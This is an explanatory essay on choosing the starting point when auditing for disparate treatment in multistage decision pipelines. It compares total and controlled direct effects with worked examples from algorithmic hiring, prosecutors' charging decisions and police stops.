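# Where an audit for disparate treatment starts: total and controlled direct effects in multistage decision pipelines

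## Total effect, controlled direct effect and the starting point

Employers that screen job applicants with software usually do it in stages. A search filter selects profiles from a database, a scoring model ranks them and shortlists the top ones, and a recruiter reads the shortlist and decides whom to interview. Such a chain of stages is called a decision pipeline. Prosecutors' offices, hospitals and child protection agencies also use pipelines that combine people and software. Disparate treatment is the legal term for treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An auditor who examines the hiring pipeline for disparate treatment asks whether an applicant would have fared differently if the software or the recruiter had perceived them as a member of another group.

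The auditor has to specify when the imagined change happens. If it happens at the recruiter's desk, the filter and the model have already processed the applicant as they were, and only the recruiter's response can differ. If it happens at the filter, the applicant's profile might never have come up in the search, and then the recruiter has nothing to respond to. The stage at which the auditor imagines the change is the starting point of the audit, and everything before it stays as it was. Two auditors who choose different starting points can reach different answers about the same system without either making a mistake.

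Many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners (Burrows, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026), but outsiders rarely see such a system whole. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an exception. It follows the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, from end to end and divides it into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst takes it on and turns it into filters and keywords. A commercial platform, TalentClue, searches its database and returns some of the profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist by hand, and the employer interviews and hires. The platform's filters include age and gender, so a candidate's group can affect the process as early as the search. But nobody records which profiles the search leaves out, so an auditor has to start at a later stage, where records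 exist.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law has two theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The main statute prohibits disparate treatment by making it unlawful to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as reproduced by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, the federal agency that enforces it). Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but burden one group more than another. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, though a plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, a search filter that drops profiles whose gender field reads "female"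 is disparate treatment. A filter that requires ten unbroken years of employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it raises a question of disparate impact if it removes more women than men.

Impact and treatment analyses also need different evidence. Impact analysis begins with selection rates. Galdón-Clavell divides one group's selection rate at a stage by that of the group with the highest rate, and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, a benchmark from the 1978 EEOC guidelines. For women on mid-salary shortlists in Barcelona, the ratio was 0.786. That figure compares actual women with actual men, who may differ in experience and skills, and the Barcelona data include neither. It is therefore good evidence of a disparity but weak evidence that anyone in the pipeline responded to a candidate's gender. An audit for treatment needs to compare outcomes for the same candidate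 under two perceptions, such as being seen as a woman and being seen as a man.

The two theories now also differ in political standing in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion would keep disparate-impact liability only as a tool for identifying practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

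### Changing a perception at a given moment

Statisticians express the auditor's question with potential outcomes. Throughout, b is the group the auditor suspects is at a disadvantage, and w is the comparison group. For a given applicant, Y(b) is the decision they would get if the decision-maker perceived them as a member of b, and Y(w) is the decision they would get if perceived as a member of w, where 1 means shortlisted and 0 means rejected. The effect of the perception on this applicant is Y(b) − Y(w), so a negative value means that being perceived as a member of b harms them. For example, an applicant with Y(b) = 0 and Y(w) = 1 would lose a place on the shortlist if perceived as a member of b.

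A recruiter reads a file once, with one impression of who sent it, so an auditor normally observes one of the two outcomes and has to infer the other. (With software, the auditor can sometimes run the same file twice.) Studies therefore aim to estimate the average difference between the two outcomes over many people, written E[Y(b) − Y(w)].

There are two reasons to start from perceived race rather than race itself. The first is that nobody can say what changing an applicant's race would involve. A person born to different parents might have grown up in another city, gone to another school and never applied. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* expresses a general doubt that any manipulation, even a hypothetical one, changes a person's race and keeps everything else fixed. The second reason is that if race takes effect at birth, almost everything on a résumé comes after it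 and may be partly its result. An auditor who compares applicants with equal résumés is then holding fixed some of the consequences under study, an error that statisticians call post-treatment bias. Dropping those items is no better because it leaves little or no information to analyse, as Rahmattalabi and Xiang argue in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022).

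Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed avoiding both problems by studying the effect of the trait as someone perceives it. A researcher can change a perception, and a perception happens at a particular moment, so whatever was settled before that moment counts as background. Experiments on hiring had worked this way for years. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy describe the best-known one in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés, four to an employer, and varied the names to suggest Black or white applicants. Résumés with names suggesting Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks. The experiment changed only the name an employer saw on picking up the résumé. Vecchione and colleagues call the result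 a "thin slice" of the hiring process, since it leaves out whatever happens before the résumé arrives and after the callback.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, do not accept that a perception of race can be changed on its own. They argue that people often perceive race and the other features relevant to a decision together, each partly making up the other, so trying to separate their effects is misguided. A recruiter who reads a different name may also read the same address or the same gap in employment differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are objecting to what they describe as the predominant view, which equates the effect of race with the effect of race perception, and equates that effect with disparate treatment.

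Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, replies that holding all else equal is a choice, not a requirement of causal inference. Leavitt's running example is a prosecutor with an arrest file. One comparison is between a Black person and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another is between a Black person arrested in Brownsville and a white person arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, which lets location vary with race as it tends to in New York. Both effects are well defined, and they can differ. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on a Spanish-language political campaign, Hispanic voters showed a preference for a Hispanic candidate under the second kind of comparison but not under the first.

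That dispute is about what else changes when the perceived group changes. Settling it doesn't determine the starting point, because the auditor still has to choose which stage of the pipeline is the first to receive the new name.

### The two effects

The definitions below follow *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020), which developed them for arrests and criminal charges. They carry over to hiring with little change. To keep the algebra short, we leave out the recruiter and treat the model's shortlist as the final decision.

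Let M = 1 if an applicant passes the filter and M = 0 if not. Each applicant has two potential results, M(b) and M(w), depending on the group that the filter registers. Let Y(z, m) be the final decision when the model registers group z and the filter's result is m. An applicant whom the filter drops never reaches the model, so Y(b, 0) = Y(w, 0) = 0. The filter and the model can in principle register different groups for the same person. For example, a filter might read the gender field while a model picks up gender from a first name. An auditor can therefore imagine changing the group that one of them registers without changing the group that the other registers.

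The total effect changes the perceived group at the filter and keeps the change in place from then on:

TE = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

The average includes all applicants. Whether a person passes the filter can change with the perceived group, and if it does, the final decision changes too.

The controlled direct effect changes only what the model registers, and sets the filter's result to "passed" on both sides:

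CDE = E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1)]

An auditor who has only the records of people who passed will average the same contrast over those people:

E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

Gaebler and colleagues call this the second-stage sample average treatment effect, or SATE_M. Other papers write it CDE_M=1. "Second-stage effect" is an easier name.

The choice of people to average over can matter a lot. Suppose that half of all applicants have a degree and the filter passes only those. The model treats degree-holders alike whatever their group, but shortlists applicants without a degree 10 points less often when it registers them as b. Averaged over all applicants, the controlled direct effect is −5 points, but the second-stage effect is zero because nobody without a degree reaches the model. The −5 reflects a fault in the model that harms no one now but would harm people if the employer relaxed the filter.

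For a pipeline in which the final decision requires passing the first stage, a little algebra connects the total effect to what happens at each stage. Since a dropped applicant always ends with 0, Y(z, M(z)) is simply M(z) times Y(z, 1), and so

TE = E[M(b)Y(b, 1) − M(w)Y(w, 1)]

Now subtract and add M(w)Y(b, 1), which is the outcome for someone who meets the filter as w and the model as b, and regroup:

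TE = E[M(w)(Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1))] + E[(M(b) − M(w))Y(b, 1)]

The first term measures how the model's decisions change when it registers b instead of w, among applicants who would pass the filter as w. Statisticians call this the natural direct effect because it keeps each person's filter result as it would have been as w, whereas the controlled direct effect sets it to "passed" for everyone. The second term measures the filter's contribution. It includes only people whose filter result depends on their perceived group and whom the model would shortlist as b. Someone whom the filter drops because of group, but whom the model would have rejected anyway, adds nothing to this term, because the final decision is the same even though the filter treated that person differently.

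### A filter and a model

Two examples show how much the total effect and the controlled direct effect can differ. Both assume that passing the filter is independent of the model's score, so the rates at the two stages can be multiplied. The percentages describe a single pool of applicants, imagined once with everyone perceived as b and once with everyone perceived as w. They do not describe two actual groups, whose pass rates could differ for other reasons.

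In the first example, the filter passes 40% of applicants as b and 50% as w, and the model shortlists 30% of those it scores in either case. Out of 1,000 applicants, 120 reach the shortlist as b and 150 as w. The direct effect is zero and the total effect is −3 percentage points. The second example keeps the filter, but its model shortlists 37.5% as b and 30% as w. The direct effect is +7.5 points, but 150 applicants reach the shortlist either way, so the total effect is zero.

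| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the filter, as b and as w | 40% and 50% | 40% and 50% |
| Model shortlists, of those it scores | 30% and 30% | 37.5% and 30% |
| Reach the shortlist, of all applicants | 12% and 15% | 15% and 15% |
| Controlled direct effect | 0 | +7.5 points |
| First term of the total effect (model) | 0 | +3.75 points |
| Second term of the total effect (filter) | −3 points | −3.75 points |
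| Total effect | −3 points | 0 |

The total effect and the controlled direct effect cannot replace each other. In the first example, an auditor who tests only the model will correctly clear it but miss the 30 places per 1,000 applicants that group b loses because of the filter. If an auditor looks only at the end of the second pipeline, they will find no effect, although both stages respond to group.

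The zero in the second example also averages over some people who gain and others who lose. Suppose that everyone who passes the filter as b would also pass as w, and that the model never scores anyone lower as b than as w. The filter then drops 100 applicants because of their perceived group, and the model would have shortlisted 30 of them as w. Among the 400 who pass in either case, the model shortlists 30 whom it would have rejected as w. So 30 people lose a place and 30 other people gain one. Title VII protects "any individual", so the gains for some applicants do not seem to remedy the losses for others.

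Real filters seldom meet the assumption that passing is unrelated to scoring. A filter that requires experience and a model that rewards it will tend to favour the same people. Suppose the 30% in the first example is the share of the whole pool that the model would shortlist if it scored everyone. Suppose again that the filter's group-dependence works only against b, so that it drops exactly 100 people in 1,000 because of group. If the model would have rejected all 100, the total effect is zero. If it would have shortlisted all 100, the total effect is −10 points. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so an auditor who tests each stage separately on the full pool, even perfectly, cannot work out the total effect without knowing which people the filter removes.

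Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, reach a similar conclusion from another definition of fairness, on which similar people should receive similar treatment. Even two stages that are each fair in this sense can form a pipeline that is unfair to any degree. One reason is that later decisions depend on who else is left. In their example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer, so a worker's chance of promotion depends on which colleagues the company hired. This dependence is also a problem for the definitions above, because Y(z, m) assumes that one applicant's result does not depend on how the pipeline treats the others. That assumption fails when, for example, a shortlist has only ten places.

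Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s resemble the first example. Men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) reproduces this gap with a simple model in which gender has no direct influence on admission. Being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by 0.2, and applying to a science department raises the chance of admission by 0.7, which together give 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In this model, the effect of being a woman on admission is −14 points if the comparison starts before the choice of department, and zero if it starts when a department opens the application.

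Departments do not work like a filter, since applicants to either kind can get in, so the decomposition above does not apply. Applicants also choose their department, perhaps under social pressure, whereas the employer runs the filter. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society might find it acceptable for admissions to depend on department even if gender influences the choice. That defence is much harder to make for an employer who takes the output of its own filter as given.

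The filter need not be the first stage either. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that a study of gender in hiring could begin when the company reviews a résumé, at the interviews or at the final decision, and could even go back to the applicant's time at college. Starting later lets the auditor treat more of the recorded information as background, which makes it easier to believe that the people being compared are alike in everything except perceived group. But, as they say, the auditor can then no longer detect discrimination that came before the starting point. Moving the start can also change the name of an effect without changing its value, since Gaebler and colleagues show that the total effect in one description of a process can be the second-stage effect in another. In the second hiring example, an auditor who starts at the model will accurately report a 7.5-point advantage for group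 b, but the report will leave out the applicants whom the filter dropped.

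## Arrest and charging decisions

Gaebler and colleagues developed the second-stage effect with arrest and charging decisions in mind. A police officer sees someone, forms an impression of their race and decides whether to arrest them. After an arrest, the officer writes an incident report. A prosecutor who has never met the person reads the report, forms an impression of their race from it and decides whether to press charges. A researcher who wants to know whether the prosecutor discriminates can often get the files of everyone the police arrested, but there may be no record of the people an officer considered arresting and let go.

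Suppose the officers discriminate too. Some of the Black people in the files would not be there if an officer had thought they were white, and the researcher may have no way of telling which ones. Gaebler and colleagues argue that a researcher can still use the files, as long as the question is only about the prosecutor and the files contain what the prosecutor saw.

### Two perceptions with an arrest in between

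The argument depends on the order of events. Let D be the person's race as the officer perceives it, and Z their race as the prosecutor perceives it. M is 1 if the officer makes an arrest, and Y is 1 if the prosecutor presses charges. Because a charge harms the person charged, a positive effect here means that being perceived as a member of b is harmful, whereas in the hiring examples it means that being perceived as a member of b is beneficial.

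The officer perceives the person's race before making the arrest, so that perception may affect both the arrest and the report. For example, the officer might describe a Black suspect's behaviour more harshly. But the arrest and the report are both complete before the prosecutor perceives the suspect's race, so the prosecutor's perception cannot affect them. If the treatment is the prosecutor's perception, a researcher can therefore hold both fixed without post-treatment bias.

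The idea of separating two deciders in this way comes from Greiner and Rubin, who suggested that a researcher could measure discrimination by the second decider even if the first had also discriminated. They used studies of race in trial courts' death penalty decisions to illustrate why timing matters. Gaebler and colleagues turned the suggestion into a formal model.

In the ideal experiment, someone would randomly describe arrestees as Black or white in the reports before the prosecutor reads them. Gaebler and colleagues describe two real experiments that come close. Robertson and colleagues asked prosecutors what they would do in hypothetical cases where the arrestee's race was randomly varied. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues hid race in police narratives that prosecutors were using for actual charging decisions.

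Without an experiment, D and Z hardly ever differ, because the prosecutor usually learns a person's race from what the officer wrote. There will be few if any arrestees whom the officer perceived as Black and the prosecutor perceived as white. The researcher has to use white arrestees with similar files in their place, and needs to say when that substitution is legitimate.

### Subset ignorability and overlap

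Gaebler and colleagues make two assumptions. They call one of them subset ignorability:

Y(z, 1) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

X is everything the researcher has on record about a case except race, and ⫫ means "is independent of". Among arrested people with the same X, the prosecutor perceived some as Black and others as white. The assumption is that these two groups would have had equal charging rates if the prosecutor had perceived them all as Black, and also equal charging rates if the prosecutor had perceived them all as white.

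This fails if prosecutors rely on information that the researcher lacks and that differs between the groups. For example, suppose prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never gets, and otherwise similar cases include a statement more often when the arrestee is white. The researcher will then mistake the influence of the statements for an influence of race. A missing factor that is equally common among similar Black and white arrestees does not cause this error.

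The other assumption is overlap:

Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0, for z = b and z = w

Overlap requires every kind of case in the files to include both Black and white arrestees. If police arrest only Black people for a certain offence, there is no white arrestee to compare them with. A researcher can check for overlap in the data and drop the kinds of cases that lack it, though the estimate then covers only the cases that remain. Researchers can't check subset ignorability this way, because it concerns the charging decisions prosecutors would have made had they perceived an arrestee's race differently.

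Under these assumptions, Gaebler and colleagues prove that the second-stage effect equals a quantity that the researcher can calculate from arrest files alone:

E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1] = Σₓ {E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]} × Pr(X = x | M = 1)

The right side includes only recorded decisions, while the left side also includes decisions that never happened. The proof starts by splitting the arrested people by x, which makes the overall effect an average of the effects within each kind of case. Within one kind of case, subset ignorability means that the average of Y(b, 1) over everyone equals its average over the people whom the prosecutor perceived as Black, and overlap guarantees that such people exist. For them, Y(b, 1) is what the prosecutor decided, so the recorded charging rate can replace the average. The same replacement works for Y(w, 1) and the people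 perceived as white.

The formula includes neither the officer's perception nor the officer's reasons for making the arrest. This is an advantage over sequential ignorability, the assumption statisticians often use to split an effect into direct and indirect parts. Sequential ignorability would also require that, among people with the same recorded features, race be unrelated to whether an officer would arrest them under either perception. That is hard to defend with a prosecutor's files, which do not contain everything the officer saw on the street.

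An example from the paper's appendix, with numbers added, shows how subset ignorability can fail. Officers encounter 300 Black and 300 white people who are alike in everything that matters to officers and prosecutors. The officers would arrest anyone they perceive as Black but only half of the people they perceive as white, so they arrest 300 Black and 150 white people. The prosecutor charges all 450, so the charging rate is 100% in both groups. But officers would not have arrested 150 of the Black arrestees if they had perceived them as white. If the prosecutor would also have dropped those 150 cases had the arrestees been described as white, perceived race decided the outcome for 150 of 450 people, an effect of 33 percentage points. If the prosecutor would have charged them anyway, the effect is zero. Data on only race and charging decisions would be identical in both scenarios.

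But a prosecutor who reads nothing but the file can single out those 150 cases only if something in the file sets them apart, such as a trivial offence. A researcher with the whole file would see that feature too, and would see that no white arrestee has it, so overlap fails and the researcher cannot get an answer for those cases from the data. The danger is greater when the researcher has only part of the file. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, argue that in police records, where one officer often makes both decisions for unrecorded reasons, subset ignorability would hold only by accident.

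Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that people perceive race separately from other features, also use a prosecutor's charging decision as an example. They argue that adjusting for an arrestee's criminal record or socioeconomic status therefore rests on a moral judgement about which responses to race are discriminatory, and that the researcher should defend it as a moral judgement. If they are right, the theorem is still valid, but what counts as "the same case with a different race" depends on what the researcher chose to put in X.

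### From the theorem to an estimate

The stratified difference in means follows directly from the formula. The researcher sorts arrestees into groups with identical recorded features and, within each group, subtracts the charging rate for white arrestees from the rate for Black arrestees. The estimate is the average of these differences, weighted by each group's share of all arrests.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 arrests, the only feature that matters is whether the officer reported seeing a drug deal. Officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence, so fewer of the reports on Black arrestees mention a deal.

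| | Report mentions a deal | No deal in the report | All arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrests | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Charges against Black arrestees | 160 of 200 (80%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 295 of 500 (59%) |
| Charges against white arrestees | 280 of 400 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Difference | +10 points | +5 points | −5 points |

The stratified estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The prosecutor is harsher on Black arrestees in both kinds of case, even though the raw rates appear to favour them by 5 points. The raw comparison is misleading because discriminatory arrests have left Black arrestees with weaker cases against them, and the prosecutor drops weak cases more often. Discrimination by the officer can therefore hide discrimination by the prosecutor from a researcher who doesn't know how strong each case looked.

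With dozens of features, most groups would contain a single arrest or none. Researchers therefore usually use a regression instead of sorting. The regression predicts the charge from race and the other features, and the coefficient on race is the estimate. This requires the same assumptions as sorting, plus one about the form of the relationship between the features and the charge.

### A simulated prosecutor

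To test the method against a known answer, Gaebler and colleagues simulated a jurisdiction with discrimination they set themselves. Of the people officers encounter, 30% are Black. Officers see a drug deal in 20% of their encounters with Black people and 30% of those with white people, while 40% of the Black people and 30% of the white people have a past drug conviction. Officers are more likely to arrest someone who is dealing, and 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person doing the same thing. They are also 10 points more likely to report a deal if the person is Black, whatever the person was doing. The prosecutor sees race, past convictions and the report, but not the behaviour itself. Gaebler and colleagues also gave the prosecutor a bias, at five levels from 20 to 40 points. For each of 25 combinations of the officers' and the prosecutor's bias,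 they generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people.

The stratified estimate and the regression were both accurate when they used race, convictions and the report, however biased the arrests were. Between 94% and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. When they left out the report, both methods understated the prosecutor's bias, and only 1% to 30% of the intervals contained the true effect. This happened because, as in the invented arrests above, Black arrestees had less often been dealing, so their reports mentioned a deal less often and the prosecutor had less reason to charge them. An analyst without the reports would mistake the effect of these weaker cases for leniency by the prosecutor.

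The error is small in absolute terms. If the true effect is 20 points, the simulation's settings imply an estimate of about 18. The intervals miss the true effect so often because they are only two or three points wide, as each dataset contains more than 20,000 arrests. A large dataset does not correct for a missing report, and the narrow interval may give the researcher more confidence in a wrong estimate.

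The simulation also shows what the second-stage effect leaves out. Officers' exaggerated reports raise a Black arrestee's chance of facing charges by 2 percentage points, because they add 10 points to the chance that the report mentions a deal, and a mention adds 20 points to the chance of a charge. Adjusting for the report removes those 2 points from the estimate, although Black arrestees still face the added risk. The adjustment is correct if the question is about the prosecutor, and Gaebler and colleagues say they do not aim to measure discrimination in the reports.

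### Felony arrests in one county

Gaebler and colleagues analysed felony arrests that police in a large US county made between 2013 and 2019. The comparison by race covers 25,918 arrests, 14,686 of Black people and 11,232 of non-Hispanic white people. The comparison by gender covers 34,871 arrests. The data include criminal history, the alleged offence, the place and time, whether there was body-camera footage, and whether the case involved a weapon, an elderly victim or a gang.

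To check overlap, they predicted each arrestee's race and gender from the other features. The vast majority of the predicted probabilities were well away from 0 and 1, so most kinds of cases had arrestees from both groups. Some offences have less overlap. For example, the kidnapping arrests in the race comparison involve 12 Black people and one white person, so a comparison within that offence alone would depend on a single white arrestee. The estimates instead come from a regression that uses all the cases.

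| | Raw charging rates | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Black compared with white arrestees | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |

Men were slightly more likely to face charges than women with similar cases. There was little sign of a difference by race, and what there was favoured Black arrestees.

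The intervals allow for chance but not for missing information. Prosecutors had some evidence that the researchers did not, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly. Gaebler and colleagues therefore used a method from Cinelli and Hazlett to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the results. The method measures strength by how much of the unexplained variation in charging the factor accounts for, and how much of the unexplained variation in race (or gender). These numbers are hard to judge on their own, so the researchers used the features they did have as benchmarks.

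A missing factor as strong as criminal history or weapon involvement could not reverse the sign of either estimate. One as strong as the alleged offence or the district could easily reverse the race estimate and would be almost strong enough to reverse the gender estimate. In the most extreme case considered, a missing factor as strong as everything on record except the alleged offence could change the race estimate from −0.8 points to more than 13.

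The estimate is so close to zero that its sign could easily change, so a possible reversal is little evidence about the role of race. A more useful question is whether missing evidence could hide a large effect. To hide an effect of 13 points, that evidence would have to matter about as much as nearly everything else in the data combined, and differ between Black and white arrestees to a similar degree. That seems unlikely, but an effect of a few points is much harder to rule out. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race and gender have limited effects on charging in this county, which seems fair.

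Results from other offices vary. As Gaebler and colleagues report, Rehavi and Starr followed nearly 40,000 people through the federal system. They found that disparate treatment in charging, specifically in the use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences, was a main cause of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences. MacDonald and Raphael found little evidence of discrimination in San Francisco, where prosecutors charged white people slightly more often than Black people in similar situations. The experiment with hypothetical cases and the one that hid race also found little evidence of discrimination. The studies cover different places, periods and kinds of charges, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

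Equal treatment by prosecutors can also coexist with a large disparity. In the county's 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly identical rates. Of the 748 charged cases, 464 involved a Black person. That is 62%, far above the Black share of the county's population. An audit that starts with the charging decision would find nothing wrong, because the imbalance already existed among the people arrested. Gaebler and colleagues treat the disparity as disparate impact, and say that it is unjustified to the extent that drug prosecutions do not serve the community's goals.

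### Moving the clock back

Gaebler and colleagues argue that even a total effect depends on where one chooses to start, and that a total effect under one description of events is a second-stage effect under another. This is their reply to the objection that an honest audit should measure the total effect from the first contact with the police onward, instead of starting so late.

In a hypothetical example, police have stopped 1,000 people. Officers would arrest 300 of them if they perceived everyone as Black and 200 if they perceived everyone as white, and the prosecutor charges half of all arrestees regardless of the race recorded in the file. If perceived race is changed at both the arrest and charging stages, 150 people are charged when everyone is perceived as Black and 100 when everyone is perceived as white, so the total effect is +5 percentage points. The second-stage effect, which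 covers only the prosecutor's response to people already arrested, is zero.

Now move the clock back to the moment when an officer spots someone. Say that officers spotted 5,000 people and stopped these 1,000. The stop becomes the first stage, and everything after it, from the arrest decision to the charge, becomes the second. Let S be 1 for the people whom officers stopped. Let C(z, 1) be the final result for a stopped person whom both the officer and the prosecutor perceive as z from then on. The second-stage effect in this longer process is

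E[C(b, 1) − C(w, 1) | S = 1]

For someone whom the police have stopped, C(z, 1) is the same thing as Y(z, M(z)), the result when the arrest decision and the charging decision both respond to z. And restricting the 5,000 people to those with S = 1 brings back the original 1,000. So the expression equals

E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w)) | S = 1]

which is the total effect from before, +5 points. The people are the same, and so are the two outcomes for each of them. Only the description of the process has changed.

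A researcher can also start the process at other points. To include discrimination in the stop itself, a researcher could measure the total effect among everyone officers spotted. This is also a second-stage effect in a longer process that starts with everyone walking through the neighbourhood, where the first stage is whether officers spot them. Similarly, the effect of the prosecutor's perception is a total effect if the process begins when the file arrives.

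| Changed perception begins at | Average over | Discrimination included | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charging decision | People arrested | Charging | Files of people arrested |
| The arrest decision | People stopped | Arrest and charging | Everyone stopped, including those let go |
| The stop decision | People spotted | Stop, arrest and charging | Everyone spotted, including those not stopped |

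Under this equivalence, each row of the table has two possible names, but the rows are still different quantities, as the +5 points and the zero in the example illustrate. They also need different data. The +5 points cannot be estimated from arrest files, because the arrest is now a result of the perception under study, and looking only at arrestees would bring back post-treatment bias. The equivalence also does not favour starting the audit later. Gaebler and colleagues write that they "do not assert any normative ordering" among the different effects, and that which one is relevant depends on the context.

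The arrest decision counts as a separate starting point only if the officer's perception can change between the stop and the arrest, as it might when a driver hands over a licence with an unexpected name. Gaebler and colleagues concede that such a change is hard to imagine in many cases where one person makes every decision, especially in the use of force.

The argument undermines the belief that measuring a total effect avoids working with a selected group. People appear in stop records because officers stopped them, and the officers may have been patrolling that neighbourhood because of its racial composition. Even if the people officers spot are close to a random sample of the neighbourhood, race is not randomly assigned among them, because residents of different races may differ in income and much else. Starting the analysis further back never reaches a natural beginning. Gaebler and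 colleagues write that "even birth cannot be considered the ultimate starting point", because the race of a child's parents was settled earlier. They add that comparisons reaching back over generations may be critical for understanding systemic discrimination.

The point about birth seems right, but some starting points still suit a particular audit better than others. An audit meant to decide whether to retrain prosecutors or hide race from them can sensibly start when the file arrives. Starting there is far too late for an audit meant to explain why so many more Black residents of the county face drug charges.

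### What a later start costs

Rahmattalabi and Xiang rely on an assumption called conditional exchangeability, which resembles subset ignorability. It requires that, among people with the same background features, perceived group be unrelated to the decisions they would get under either perception and to the values that any later variables would take.

Starting the audit later usually makes this assumption easier to believe, but it hides earlier discrimination. For example, if a study of traffic stops starts at the arrest decision, the researcher can compare drivers whose searches turned out the same way, but will miss any tendency of officers to search Black drivers more readily.

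Starting the audit at a later stage does not always make the comparison more credible. In the 1,000 invented arrests above, discrimination by officers left Black and white arrestees with cases of different strength. An audit starting at the charging decision gave a credible comparison only because the reports showed that difference.

Starting the audit earlier requires more guesswork, because the researcher has to estimate what the later variables would have been. Rahmattalabi and Xiang do this one stage at a time. For traffic stops, they fit a model that uses the background features and race to predict whether an officer searches a driver. They use it to estimate whether the officer would have searched each driver if the officer had perceived the driver's race differently. They do the same for the result of the search, setting it to "nothing found" wherever the model predicts no search.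 They then predict the arrest from all of these variables. An error at one stage can carry over into the next.

The method was first tried on a simulated hiring process, with an interview score followed by a hiring decision and an adjustable bias towards men at each stage. As the bias in the interview scores increased, the effect measured from before the interview rose with it, while the effect measured from after the interview stayed almost flat. The two effects matched only when the interview scores were unbiased.

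Their case study uses Stanford Open Policing Project data on vehicle stops of Black and white drivers in New Orleans. When the analysis starts at the search decision, they estimate that being perceived as Black raises the chance of a search by 5.5 percentage points, the chance that officers find contraband by 1.5 points and the chance of an arrest by 8.2 points. When it starts at the arrest decision, the estimated effect on arrest is 3.9 points. Starting one stage later therefore cuts the estimate by more than half for the same city, officers and drivers.

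The size of that drop is a little odd. If extra searches explained all of the 4.3 points, nearly four in five of those searches would have to end in an arrest, but the estimates for searches and contraband suggest that only about one in four found anything. Perhaps officers often search people after deciding to arrest them, in which case the search is not really an earlier stage than the arrest decision. The data also don't record the order of frisks and vehicle searches, which is why Rahmattalabi and Xiang merged them into one decision.

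Other parts of the analysis call for caution. To ensure overlap, they removed the combinations of categories in which all the drivers were Black or all were white, which made up 21% of the data. They adjusted for the district, the time and the officer's assignment, among other things, but the features they list do not include the driver's behaviour during the stop, which could influence both the search and the arrest. Both of their starting points come after the stop, so neither estimate includes any discrimination in whom the officers pulled over.

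The choice of starting point matters for repairing a system as well as for auditing it. Rahmattalabi and Xiang trained models to predict the arrests that would have occurred if officers had perceived every driver as white. When they corrected only the arrest decision, the predicted arrest rates for Black and white drivers still differed by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 8.3 in the original data. When they also corrected the search and its result, the gap fell to 1.1 points. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%, measured against the arrests officers actually made.

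## Police stops and the use of force

The prosecutor in the charging example reads a report that someone else wrote, and a researcher can ask for a copy. A police officer on patrol has no such file, and the same officer sees a person, decides whether to stop them and then decides whether to use force. Whatever made the officer suspicious enough to stop someone may also make the officer quicker to use handcuffs, and little of it is recorded.

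Disparate treatment is harder to audit when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force than when an officer and a prosecutor make separate decisions. The officer usually forms one impression of the person's race and keeps it, so an audit can rarely start at the decision to use force. The officer's suspicion also influences both decisions, but no document records it in a form that a researcher could hold fixed. Stop records also leave out everyone the officer saw but did not stop.

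### Suspicion that nobody records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out how these gaps affect studies of police force. They analyse encounters, defined as any occasion on which an officer sights a civilian, whether or not a stop follows. They imagine replacing the civilian with a person of another race while keeping the location, time of day and criminal activity the same. Everything that signals race changes with the person, including skin tone, dialect and clothing, so the change is broader than altering a word in a prosecutor's file. A department's decision to patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily counts as background.

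They draw the process as a graph that connects the civilian's race, the officer's suspicion, the stop and the use of force. Arrows run from race to the stop and to force, because officers may discriminate at either point. Arrows also run from suspicion to the stop and to force, and from the stop to force. No arrow connects race and suspicion, so the graph allows strong suspicion to be equally common in encounters with minority and white civilians.

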